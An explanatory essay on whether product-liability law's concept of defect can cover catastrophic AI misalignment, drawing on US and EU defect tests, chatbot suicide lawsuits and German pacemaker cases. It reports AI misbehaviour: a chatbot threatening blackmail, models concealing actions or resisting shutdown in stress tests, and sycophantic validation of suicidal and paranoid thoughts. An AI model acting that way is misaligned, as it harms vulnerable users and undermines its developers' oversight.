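# Can product liability's concept of defect define catastrophic AI misalignment?

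## What "defect" means in law and what "misalignment" means in AI research

Product liability is the branch of civil law that requires a product's makers and sellers to pay for injuries caused by a defect, the legal term for a fault in the product. In AI research, misalignment means a system's tendency to pursue aims or act in ways that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The two concepts developed separately, but they are now connected because AI companies sell their models to the public and some legal scholars think courts should treat those models as products. If these scholars are right, a dangerously misaligned model might simply count as a defective product.

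In one case, a toaster's heating element stays on after the toast pops up, and the hot casing burns a child. The parents sue, an engineer takes the toaster apart, and a court awards damages for the burn. In another, an AI model would take control of other people's computers and money if it got the chance, but it has never had one. Nobody has been hurt, so nobody can sue. Yet most people who learned of the model's tendency would think something was wrong with it, and probably something worse than a faulty toaster. Whether the legal term for the toaster's fault, "defect", can also cover the model's depends on what role the burn plays in the toaster case.

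### How American law defines a defect

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case, so no single statute defines a defect. The closest substitutes are two summaries, called "Restatements", from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. They don't bind courts, but many courts follow them. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law-school casebook, reproduces the main sections. The older summary, section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), made sellers liable for physical harm from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", even if they had taken all possible care and had no contract with the injured person. Lawyers call this strict liability, meaning that the claimant has to prove the product was defective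 but not that its maker was careless.

Under section 1 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a business that sells or distributes a defective product is liable for harm to persons or property that the defect causes. Under section 2, a product is defective if it has any of three types of defect "at the time of sale or distribution".

A manufacturing defect is a product's departure from its own intended design, however careful the maker was. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the textbook example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. A design defect is in the blueprint, so every unit shares it. A design is defective when the seller could have reduced foreseeable risks of harm by adopting a "reasonable alternative design", and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe.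 A product has a warning defect when better instructions or warnings could have reduced those risks, and omitting them makes the product not reasonably safe. A toaster could have a badly soldered switch in one unit (a manufacturing defect), a casing that overheats in every unit (a design defect), or a manual that doesn't mention the hot casing (a warning defect).

Courts identify a manufacturing defect by comparing the product with its blueprint. When the blueprint itself is in question, American courts have used two other tests. Under the consumer expectations test, which grew out of section 402A, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits when a jury compares it with a feasible safer design. Sharkey attributes the shift from the first test to the second to a change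 in the kind of case that reached the courts. In 1965 most claims concerned products like the fractured bottle. Later claimants more often sued over complex products that matched their blueprints, and judges found a strict test based on expectations harder to justify in those cases.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes California's standard jury instruction on the risk-utility test. The claimant first has to prove that the defendant made or sold the product, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. The burden then shifts to the defendant, which loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how grave and how likely the potential harm was, whether a safer design was feasible when the product was made, and that design's cost and other disadvantages.

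Suppose, for example, that a thermal cut-off would add $2 to the cost of each toaster, and that without it one toaster in 100,000 causes a burn that costs $400,000 to treat and compensate. The cut-off then saves an average of $4 per toaster and costs $2, so a design without it looks defective. The calculation needs only the probability and size of the injury, so the result is the same whether the burn has happened to a real claimant or the manufacturer has only forecast it.

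States apply different tests for design defects. In Texas, a claimant must prove that a safer alternative design existed, whereas California treats the alternative as one factor among several. Sharkey reports that most courts use some form of risk-utility test but that few have adopted the Restatement's demanding version. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to adopt the Restatement (Third) in *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014). The case also shows that property damage alone can count as harm. Lightning had struck near the Tinchers' house and punctured its steel gas tubing, and the house caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

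The consumer expectations test is hard to apply to an AI catastrophe because the victims would mostly be people who had never used the model, and it's hard to say what a bystander expects of a product that somebody else bought. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 federal appeals decision, *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives*, about a person who had turned fertilizer into a weapon. The court dismissed the injured claimants' case against the manufacturer because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect, even though farmers were not the people in danger.

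### The European definition

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective when it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that EU or national law requires. The first test depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect, not any particular buyer. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. The directive covers death and personal injury, medically recognized damage to psychological health, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, and to data used even partly for work. Only human beings can claim, not companies, and they cannot claim for pure economic loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination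 alone. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, these rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive with much the same test of safety governs earlier products.

### What researchers mean by misalignment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment backed by many governments, defines a misaligned system as one with "a propensity to exhibit behaviours that conflict with the intentions" of its developers, its users, a particular community or society as a whole, depending on the context. Its examples include giving false information, concealing undesirable actions and resisting shutdown. It also describes an early version of a well-known chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. That chatbot counts as misaligned because nobody intended such outputs,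 whether or not the user was harmed. The report leaves open whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse.

Researchers differ over whether misalignment lies in a system's goals or its behavior. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) compares several definitions from the philosophical literature. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call a system's goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human point of view. Joe Carlsmith applies the term to unintended behavior that stems from problems with the system's objectives. Leonard Dung's definition covers goals, values and objective functions that fail to match what the designers wanted. All of these definitions depend on what people intend or want, and none mentions a victim.

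Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, distinguishes misalignment from injury. An aligned system can do harm by accident or through effects outside the model, and a misaligned one may never harm anybody, so a bad outcome alone cannot establish that the system was misaligned. Großmann notes that OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, now classify unauthorized or deceptive behavior as misalignment whether or not it ends in harm. Some writers use the word more broadly, for any behavior with harmful results. Großmann objects that this makes almost every failure "unintended" in retrospect. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions of the time, it would have done well. If transformers led to disaster years later, a definition based on consequences would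 reclassify the system as misaligned.

Großmann draws a comparison with negligence law, in which courts judge conduct by what people could have known when they acted. The remedy is to set the standard beforehand, for instance in a behavior specification, a developer's published statement of how its model should act. Großmann doubts that human values can ever supply a stable standard, since people disagree about them and change their minds. That worry is fair for a chatbot's politics or manners, but it applies much less to a model that would seize other people's computers, because hardly anyone intends that, whatever their values.

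Misalignment also comes in degrees, and most of it is harmless. Thorstad's example of harmless misalignment is a system that places slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea. He describes dangerous misalignment more narrowly, in two ways. In "catastrophic underweighting", a system treats some forms of human disempowerment as far less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that achievable amounts of that goal outweigh the disempowerment of humanity. The broader term, catastrophic misalignment, covers any misalignment that could lead to mass death, lasting loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale.

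Thorstad thinks nobody has yet shown that such systems are likely. He grants that power is useful for many goals, but points out that money is useful to him too, and he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that language models have a similar grasp of competing considerations. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a model will do when given tools and a task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes studies in which models took deceptive or harmful actions that served their goals. It adds that many of the most worrying examples come from staged stress tests, with conflicting instructions or threats of shutdown, and not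 from ordinary use. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) disagree with Thorstad and argue that misaligned AI agents with general intelligence would pose catastrophic risks. They also hold that well-aligned agents would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, so a catastrophe would not prove misalignment, nor would the absence of one rule it out.

The dispute is about how probable catastrophic misalignment is. Both camps can use the same definition, under which a claim of catastrophic misalignment describes a system's tendencies rather than injuries it has caused. The word "catastrophic" does refer to injury, but only to injury that could happen. AI companies also define catastrophe by possible harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than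 $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. That threshold applies to misuse as well as misalignment, and it is based on deaths and financial losses that a court would also count, but before they occur.

### Where injury enters the legal concept

Injury plays three roles in product liability. It is part of the concept of defect, since a defect is mostly a risk of certain injuries. It triggers a claim, since nobody can sue before suffering damage. It also serves as evidence, since an accident can help to prove that the product had a fault. A model that has hurt nobody may therefore still be defective.

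A product can be defective without injuring anyone. Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) assesses defectiveness at the time of sale, when the toaster has not yet burned anyone. Its definition of a design defect refers to foreseeable risks of harm. Its definition of a manufacturing defect does not mention harm, only a departure from the intended design, although Texas courts add that the departure must make the product unreasonably dangerous. Sharkey quotes a California court as saying that a defect, even one that is latent at first, is "ultimately objectively measurable". The fractured Coca-Cola bottle was defective on the shelf, and would have been even if a shopkeeper had thrown it away unopened.

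The toaster calculation also applies to an AI model that could cause a catastrophe, but it requires a probability, which is hard to estimate. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 billion loss, the figure in OpenAI's framework, the expected loss is $1,000, and almost no precaution is worth the money. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $1 million. Engineers can estimate how often toasters overheat because there are a lot of toasters. No comparable record exists for models that seize resources, and people as well informed as Thorstad and Dung disagree about whether the risk is serious, so the difficulty lies in measuring the risk rather than in defining a defect.

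Product liability does limit which kinds of injury count. They must be injuries to persons or property or, in Europe, to data. Mass death qualifies, but a lasting loss of human control over AI systems might not if it killed no one and damaged nothing.

Product liability, by contrast, applies only after a defect has harmed a particular person. Section 1 of the Restatement imposes liability for harm that the defect has caused, and a California jury can weigh risks against benefits only after the claimant has proved an injury. In Europe, the right to compensation belongs to a person "who suffers damage caused by a defective product". Sharkey defends this arrangement as a deterrent because a company that expects to pay for injuries later has a reason to test its product now. This reasoning works well for products such as toasters, but it assumes that the company will still exist after the accident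 and can afford the compensation.

An accident can be evidence of a defect, but it is not necessary and not always sufficient. The CALI chapter includes *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, a 2007 Texas Supreme Court decision about a nearly new pickup truck that hit two parked cars. The truck's rear axle had come loose from its springs. The owner argued that this made him lose control, while Ford argued that the crash tore the axle loose. A jury believed the owner and awarded him $215,380. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jurors whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications, and in Texas a malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect. Ramakrishnan notes that many other states let a claimant go to a jury on a clear malfunction without further proof. The European directive goes further. When an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use causes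 the damage, as in the directive's example of an exploding glass bottle, the court presumes a defect and the defendant has to rebut it.

All these rules concern what an accident proves, but a defect can also be proved in other ways. An engineer can measure a bolt against its specification, or run a hundred toasters until one overheats. The counterpart for AI models is the stress test. It is uncertain how well a model's behavior under staged conditions predicts its behavior in ordinary use, but courts have long put similar questions to expert witnesses. Still, many faults are discovered only because somebody got hurt, and a claimant without an accident will usually struggle to know where to look.

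So only the trigger strictly requires an injury to have happened. A judge who finds the bottle defective is finding that it was already defective when the seller sold it. A lawyer who called it defective the day before the explosion would therefore have been right, even though an ordinary claim for compensation won't produce a ruling until someone is injured.

### Being defective and having to pay

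The skeptic's answer also confuses whether a product is defective with who pays for the harm. European law separates these questions. A manufacturer escapes liability for a defective product if it proves that it never put the product on the market, or that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. (American product liability also requires a sale or distribution.) Conversely, some EU countries have schemes that compensate people for harm from medicines that are not defective. A court that rejects a claim over an AI model may therefore have decided very little about the model, since its reason may be the trigger, the lack of a sale, or a defense, and only sometimes the concept of defect.

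For any real AI system, then, it makes sense to ask whether it is defective, under which test, and how early the defect could have been established in law. Where the concept of defect fails, the next step is to identify which part failed. Catastrophic misalignment makes four parts of the concept hard to apply.

One is latent misalignment, which is present in a model but has not yet caused harm. The definition of defect can cover it, as the fractured bottle shows, but liability arises only once harm occurs.

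There may also be no claimant when harm is diffuse. A model might make millions of people slightly worse informed, or slightly more dependent on it. These injuries may be real and already present, but no one person would have a case worth bringing.

Some catastrophes cannot be undone. Compensation requires a survivor to receive it, a court to order it and a defendant with the money to pay it, and some risks are uninsurable because no company or insurer could cover the loss. A liability claim arises only after an injury, so it would come too late in these cases even if the definition of defect fit them well.

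The last difficulty is that AI agents can act in ways nobody designed. A manufacturing defect is a departure from an intended design, and proving a design defect usually requires comparing the design with a better one. Ramakrishnan points out that developers find a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, through automated trial and error, so the weights are "discovered rather than designed". An engineer can compare a toaster with its blueprint, but it is not clear what design a dangerous tendency that emerged in training could be compared with.

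## Chatbot injury lawsuits: where misalignment and defect coincide

All four difficulties are smaller when a chatbot has already hurt somebody. Since 2024, American families have sued AI companies over deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots. Their lawyers mostly use ordinary product liability terms, such as defective design, missing warnings and safer alternatives. The legal concept of defect is most likely to fit misalignment in cases like these.

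### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded it in April 2023 and died by suicide the following February. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked. The account below comes from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). The judge had to take Garcia's allegations as true because the only question at that stage was whether her case could go ahead.

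Garcia alleges that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months. He spent most of his time there with characters from *Game of Thrones*, who exchanged romantic and sexual messages with him. He quit his school basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. His parents took away his phone, but he found it five days later and told one of the characters that he could "come home" to her right now. The chatbot's reply encouraged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

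The defendants argued that Character.AI is a service, not a product. American courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. Sharkey gives the example of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, whose publisher escaped product liability after readers relied on the book and became severely ill. But a Florida court had let a man sue Lyft over an app that allegedly distracted the driver who hit him, because his complaint was about the app and not any ideas in it. The judge in *Garcia* made the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concern defects in the app, but not where they concern the ideas or expressions inside it.

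Several of the alleged defects on the permitted side of that line have little to do with alignment. The app didn't check users' ages, had no way to report a problem, and didn't let users block indecent content. A perfectly aligned model could run inside an app with all of these faults. Another alleged defect, that characters were programmed to stutter and say "uhm" like humans, is closer to the model's behavior. An alignment researcher would first notice the replies that drew a suicidal child closer, and those replies consist of words. The judge connected the replies to the design by reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but it's unclear how far a claim about the words alone would have got.

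The judge also let Garcia's negligence and failure-to-warn claims proceed, reasoning that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech, because it wasn't clear that any human had chosen what to express.

The parties settled in January 2026. The court had not reached the merits, as a legal survey on Mondaq notes, so it never ruled on whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. The case established only that one federal judge thought such a claim could go to trial. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, offers the skeptical reading that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope".

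### Raine and First County Bank

Two suits against OpenAI concern the model's behavior more directly. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for his parents, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged and validated "whatever Adam expressed", including his most self-destructive thoughts, and drew him away from his family. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT kept discussing suicide with him when it should have stopped.

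The lawyers trace this behavior to changes in OpenAI's instructions. In 2022, they say, ChatGPT refused to answer questions about self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before launching its GPT-4o model, OpenAI replaced the refusal with an instruction to let users "feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". It also told the model not to "encourage or enable self-harm", and the lawyers argue that the model could not follow both instructions. In February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300.

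Claimants in design cases often need an engineer to devise a safer alternative design, but this history lets the Raines point to one that OpenAI had already released. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their argument that OpenAI already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI's refusal rule is another possible alternative design.

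In *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, the victim was someone other than the chatbot's user. The bank is executor for Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over a "defective product that validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother". Courthouse News quotes an exchange from the case in which Soelberg wrote that his mother and her friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents, and ChatGPT's reply treated this as part of an assassination plot.

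Soelberg's own estate has brought a separate federal suit. In *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, the estate's lawyers at Hagens Berman say ChatGPT should have challenged false premises, flagged signs of paranoid psychosis, and ended conversations that put an identified person at risk. OpenAI could, in principle, have built all of these safeguards.

According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines also rely on the consumer expectations test. That test fits Adams's claim badly because she was a bystander. The risk-utility test fits it better because it can count risks to anyone. It also matches the purpose California's Supreme Court gave strict liability in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, which was to make manufacturers bear the cost of injuries instead of "the injured persons who are powerless to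 protect themselves" (quoted in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*).

In *Raine*, OpenAI mainly disputes causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a court filing in which the company argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. In a bystander's suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI makes the related argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

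Neither argument requires ChatGPT's replies to have been good. The 100 referrals also help both sides. They suggest that the chatbot was directing Adam to help, but also that it repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge joined *Raine*, *First County Bank* and ten other cases into one proceeding, over the objections of the Raines and the bank, and paused them all until a trial judge took over (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The suit by Soelberg's estate is still proceeding separately because a federal judge refused in April to pause it for the state proceedings (Daily Journal, 2026). Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 pending suits against OpenAI by June.

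### The Raine complaint under California's jury instruction

California's standard jury instruction on the risk-utility test is number 1204. Suppose the jurors in *Raine* received it and the Raines could prove what they allege.

The parents would first have to show that OpenAI made or distributed the product. OpenAI plainly supplied ChatGPT, but it could dispute that ChatGPT is a product at all. The *Garcia* ruling doesn't bind California's courts, and Sharkey describes a split there over social media. One state judge held that product liability assumes "a static thing", while a federal judge went through the platforms' features one by one and allowed claims about some of them. (The AI LEAD Act, a proposed federal law, would settle the matter by classing AI systems as products.)

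Next, the parents would have to show that there was harm, which nobody disputes, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. OpenAI's defense concerns causation. A substantial factor must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would not decide the question by themselves.

If the parents proved all this, OpenAI would lose unless it showed that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jurors would first consider the gravity of the potential harm, a child's death, and then its likelihood. The relevant likelihood is the chance of a death once the software has flagged the conversation, because the disputed design choice only affects people who talk about self-harm, and the Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI's own systems tracked Adam's decline. That chance must be a good deal higher than the tiny chance for an average user.

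The Raines' best point is that a safer design was feasible, since OpenAI had used the refusal rule for well over a year. Its direct cost would also have been low. The lawyers allege that the main drawback for OpenAI was that a refusal interrupts the conversation, so users spend less time on the product.

OpenAI's best argument rests on the last factor on the list, the disadvantages of the alternative. Someone in distress who gets a flat refusal may feel more alone, and a chatbot that stays in the conversation may talk some people out of suicide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a refusal rule one flagged conversation in 10,000 contributes to a death, which a court values at $5 million. The expected harm is then $500 per conversation. If refusals under the rule would themselves contribute to a death in one conversation in 20,000, the expected harm with the rule is $250, and the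 old rule was safer. If they would do so in one in 5,000, the expected harm with the rule is $1,000, and OpenAI was right to drop it. A third design, in which the chatbot kept talking but stopped agreeing and brought in a person, might be better than either.

If anyone has measured the real frequencies, the numbers are probably in OpenAI's files. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), plaintiffs will ask for internal safety evaluations and records of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behavior. Since OpenAI would have the burden of proof by this point, a lack of good numbers would hurt it more than it would hurt the Raines.

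On the facts alleged, ChatGPT was probably defective under the risk-utility test. Causation is the weaker part of the case. An expert with access to the instructions could have identified the defect in May 2024, when OpenAI dropped the refusal rule. The Raines could not sue over their son's death until 11 months later, and they still have no ruling.

The behavior at issue is also a clear alignment fault that researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and please users even when it shouldn't. If OpenAI had trained or instructed ChatGPT to stop validating suicidal thoughts, it would have fixed both the legal fault and the alignment fault.

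The Raines' lawyers, however, insist that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", and a system that does exactly what its developer wants is not misaligned with that developer. But they also quote OpenAI's instruction not to encourage self-harm, and on the day they sued, OpenAI wrote that its top priority was to avoid making "a hard moment worse". If the allegations are true, OpenAI most likely deliberately made a chatbot that kept people talking, but did not intend what this led to in Adam's case. A design-defect claim can succeed either way because the maker's intentions are not part of the test, whereas they do determine whether the model was misaligned with its developer. So both concepts apply to the same behavior in *Raine*, but for different reasons.

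### Sharkey's case for product liability

Sharkey made the general argument for such suits in 2024, before any of these rulings. She thinks product liability has always expanded to cover dangerous new technology. When cars arrived, *MacPherson v. Buick* let injured drivers and pedestrians sue a manufacturer they had never dealt with. Mass production later led courts to adopt strict liability. For AI, she would have courts ask whether a company mass-produces the product and whether it exposes many people to harm, rather than whether it is tangible. ChatGPT easily meets this test, since everyone gets the same underlying system, whereas a model adapted to a single law firm's work looks more like a service. Another approach she suggests is to put liability on whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. In *Raine* that would presumably be OpenAI, which could change the behavior for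 every user at once.

She argues that lawsuits give developers a reason to test before release and also bring out information that no regulator has. Clinical trials miss some of a drug's dangers, which emerge only when a larger and more varied group of patients takes it. Those patients' lawsuits push manufacturers to disclose the dangers, and regulators can then act on them. Manufacturers also have duties after a sale, so in her view an AI developer can't just test a model once and file the results. She wants to combine liability with regulation, as the American system for medicines does with review before sale and lawsuits afterwards.

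The chatbot cases give this argument some support. The Raines' lawyers accuse OpenAI of cutting short its safety testing to launch GPT-4o in May 2024, which looks like a failure of deterrence. But the lawyers who filed *Garcia* that October describe it as the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company, so OpenAI had little reason to fear one in May. Since then OpenAI has announced new safeguards and, in August 2026, introduced a ChatGPT for teenagers. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections don't work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Lawsuits may have prompted these changes, but bad publicity and official investigations would have pushed OpenAI in the same direction.

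This kind of deterrence is also selective. A company that has faced 20 suits over suicide and delusion has a strong reason to test for those harms, but much less reason to test for a danger that no one has ever sued over.

### What makes these cases work

The families' cases fit the legal concept of defect so well partly because each has an identifiable victim whose parents or estate can sue, which has nothing to do with how badly the model behaved. Chatbots have presumably flattered far more people into smaller mistakes, and hardly any of those people will sue.

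The families also have a record of what happened. Adam Raine's chats carry dates and times, and the bank's lawyers rely on conversations that Soelberg posted on social media, as Courthouse News reported. Without these records, the families would be in the position of the truck owner in *Ledesma*, with a terrible outcome and no clear proof of its cause. The developer also knew how to change the behavior shown in the logs, because it had changed the relevant instructions twice. If the behavior had emerged from training and nobody knew how to remove it, the Raines would have had no ready alternative design to offer.

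OpenAI can also afford the damages. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) values the company at more than $850 billion. At the hypothetical figure of $5 million per death used above, a thousand deaths would come to $5 billion, less than the $18 billion Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay to settle claims from nearly every state over harm to children.

State attorneys general can sue without a named victim. Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker early in 2026, in what Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. PPC Land (2026) reports that the Florida suit's ten counts include strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, and that the state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Besides suicides and mass shootings,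 Florida's lawyers list users who "have lost critical thinking skills", an injury that few individuals could sue over. In September, Calvert's *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026) still treated the outcome as open.

On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI, seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). The states rely on consumer-protection law and accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about how safe ChatGPT is and how well the company tests it. According to Fortune, they also complain of rogue AI agents, and Idaho's lawyers allege "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". That is about as close as any of these suits comes to catastrophic misalignment. But Idaho could win by proving that OpenAI misled consumers, without the court having to decide whether the model was defective.

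## Recalled pacemakers and robotaxis: defect without an accident

The families in the chatbot lawsuits could sue only because somebody had died. European product liability law and American vehicle-safety law have both treated products as defective before any accident. In Germany, courts held a company liable for two pacemakers that, as far as anyone knows, were working when surgeons removed them. In the United States, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 driverless taxis for driving past stopped school buses, although none had hit anyone while doing so. These cases are about as close as existing law comes to latent misalignment.

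### Two pacemakers that nobody examined

A pacemaker is an implant that uses electrical pulses to keep the heart beating properly. Two German patients, whom the courts call B. and W., received US-made pacemakers, a Guidant Pulsar 470 and a Guidant Meridian 976, in September 1999 and April 2000. On 22 July 2005 the importer, which later merged with Boston Scientific's German company, wrote to doctors that a part sealing the devices could gradually decay. The battery could then run down early, and the pacemaker might stop working without warning. The importer advised doctors to consider replacing the devices in patients who depended on them, and offered free replacements even if the warranty had expired.

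Surgeons replaced both pacemakers that autumn. Nobody tested the old ones, which no longer exist. The patients' health insurer, AOK Sachsen-Anhalt, then sued for €2,655.38 over B.'s pacemaker and €5,914.07 over W.'s. These sums were a share of what the original implants had cost, reduced for the years the patients had already used them.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) reported the failure rates in its final ruling in the case, *Produkthaftung im Bereich der Medizintechnik* (2015). In its 2005 letter, the importer wrote that 78,000 devices had originally been sold and about 28,000 were still in patients worldwide. It predicted that between 0.17% and 0.51% of these, or roughly 48 to 143 devices, would fail during their remaining life. In January 2006 the manufacturer raised the estimate to between 0.31% and 0.88%. An expert witness put the probability of failure at 17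 to 20 times the usual level for pacemakers. But more than 99% of the devices would keep working, and the importer knew of no test that could predict which ones would fail.

This made the insurer's case difficult. Like the truck owner in *Ledesma*, the insurer could not show that the particular product had a fault, but he at least had an accident as evidence. The insurer could prove only that B. and W. had pacemakers from a bad batch.

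The German judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether that was enough, and in *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH v AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015) the court said it was. The 1985 directive's test is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, which the court said depends on what a product is for and who uses it. Pacemaker patients are especially vulnerable, so they can expect an especially high level of safety. The court also relied on the devices' "abnormal potential for damage" (English version quoted in Sanchez-Graells, *Don't skip a beat*). Once a group or production series of such products has a potential defect, a court may therefore classify every unit in it as defective without finding the fault in the unit at issue.

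The Bundesgerichtshof held that the pacemakers were defective because they belonged to product groups with a notably higher risk of failure, and it didn't need to decide whether the fault lay in the design or the manufacturing. The raised risk was itself the defect, so B.'s pacemaker was defective even if its seal would have lasted for decades. The court did not simply presume, as a shortcut in proof, that B.'s pacemaker had a bad seal because many others did. Its view seems right for a pacemaker, because a patient can't rely on a device that may stop without warning, even if hers may turn out to be one of the good ones.

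The importer also argued that science could not have revealed the fault when it sold the devices. This defense failed because the expert had found that the seals fell short of 1999 standards and that better ones were possible at the time. So the pacemakers were defective from the day they were sold, about six years before the warning letter and sixteen before the final judgment.

### Surgery as the injury

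The insurer still had to show an injury, because the 1985 directive only covers death, personal injury and damage to property. Neither pacemaker had failed, but the Court of Justice of the European Union counted the preventive surgery to replace them as an injury. It held that compensation should cover whatever is needed to restore the level of safety that the patient was entitled to expect, which for a defective pacemaker includes the cost of replacing it.

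The court was more cautious about a second device in the same proceedings, a defibrillator, which shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. A magnetic switch in this model could stick, and in one setting the defibrillator would then fail to respond to a deadly rhythm. The importer had only advised doctors to deactivate the switch, but one patient had the whole device replaced in March 2006, and his insurer claimed more than €20,000. The court left the German judges to decide whether deactivating the switch would have been enough. If so, the manufacturer did not have to pay for the operation.

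### How far the series argument goes

Some lawyers thought the court had gone too far. In *European Court Ruling On Product Liability For Defective Medical Devices* (2015), Hunton & Williams, a law firm that advises manufacturers, gives the example of a line of home thermostats with a 1% chance of misreading the temperature. It seems odd to call every one of them defective, but the firm saw nothing in the judgment's wording that clearly prevents it. In *Defective Products* (2015), West read the ruling more narrowly, as covering only products for vulnerable users that have an abnormally high potential for damage.

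German courts have since leaned towards the narrow reading. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Produkthaftung* (2023), the claimant had received an artificial hip in 2007, and surgeons had to replace it in 2011 because its ceramic lining had broken. Unlike the pacemaker patients, she had a product that had failed, but she still lost. The appeal court found the data on breakages wholly inadequate. It also thought that her 36-millimeter lining belonged to a different product group from smaller ones, which have thicker walls. Even on the comparison she wanted, a breakage rate of 0.82% against 0.2% for linings of all sizes, it would not have found a series defect. It also distinguished her situation from a pacemaker patient's, because suspicion of a fault is a reason to take a pacemaker out, whereas nobody would replace a hip as a precaution against a 0.82% chance of breakage. The Bundesgerichtshof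 agreed that she had not proved a defect.

The hip's failure rate of 0.82% is higher than the rate the importer first predicted for the pacemakers, so there can't be a fixed percentage at which a series becomes defective. The courts seem to care about how far the rate exceeds the normal one (about 4 times for the hip, 17 to 20 times for the pacemakers) and about what happens to the patient if the product fails.

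The preamble to the EU's 2024 product liability directive also covers products with an especially high risk of causing damage, such as life-sustaining medical devices. It allows a court to find such a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This is a little stricter than the 2015 judgment, where a "potential defect" in the series was enough. But medical devices are only an example, so a claimant could argue that some AI models belong in the same class. The directive also requires courts to consider product recalls when they assess defectiveness, although a recall doesn't by itself create a presumption of a defect.

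### Waymo and the school buses

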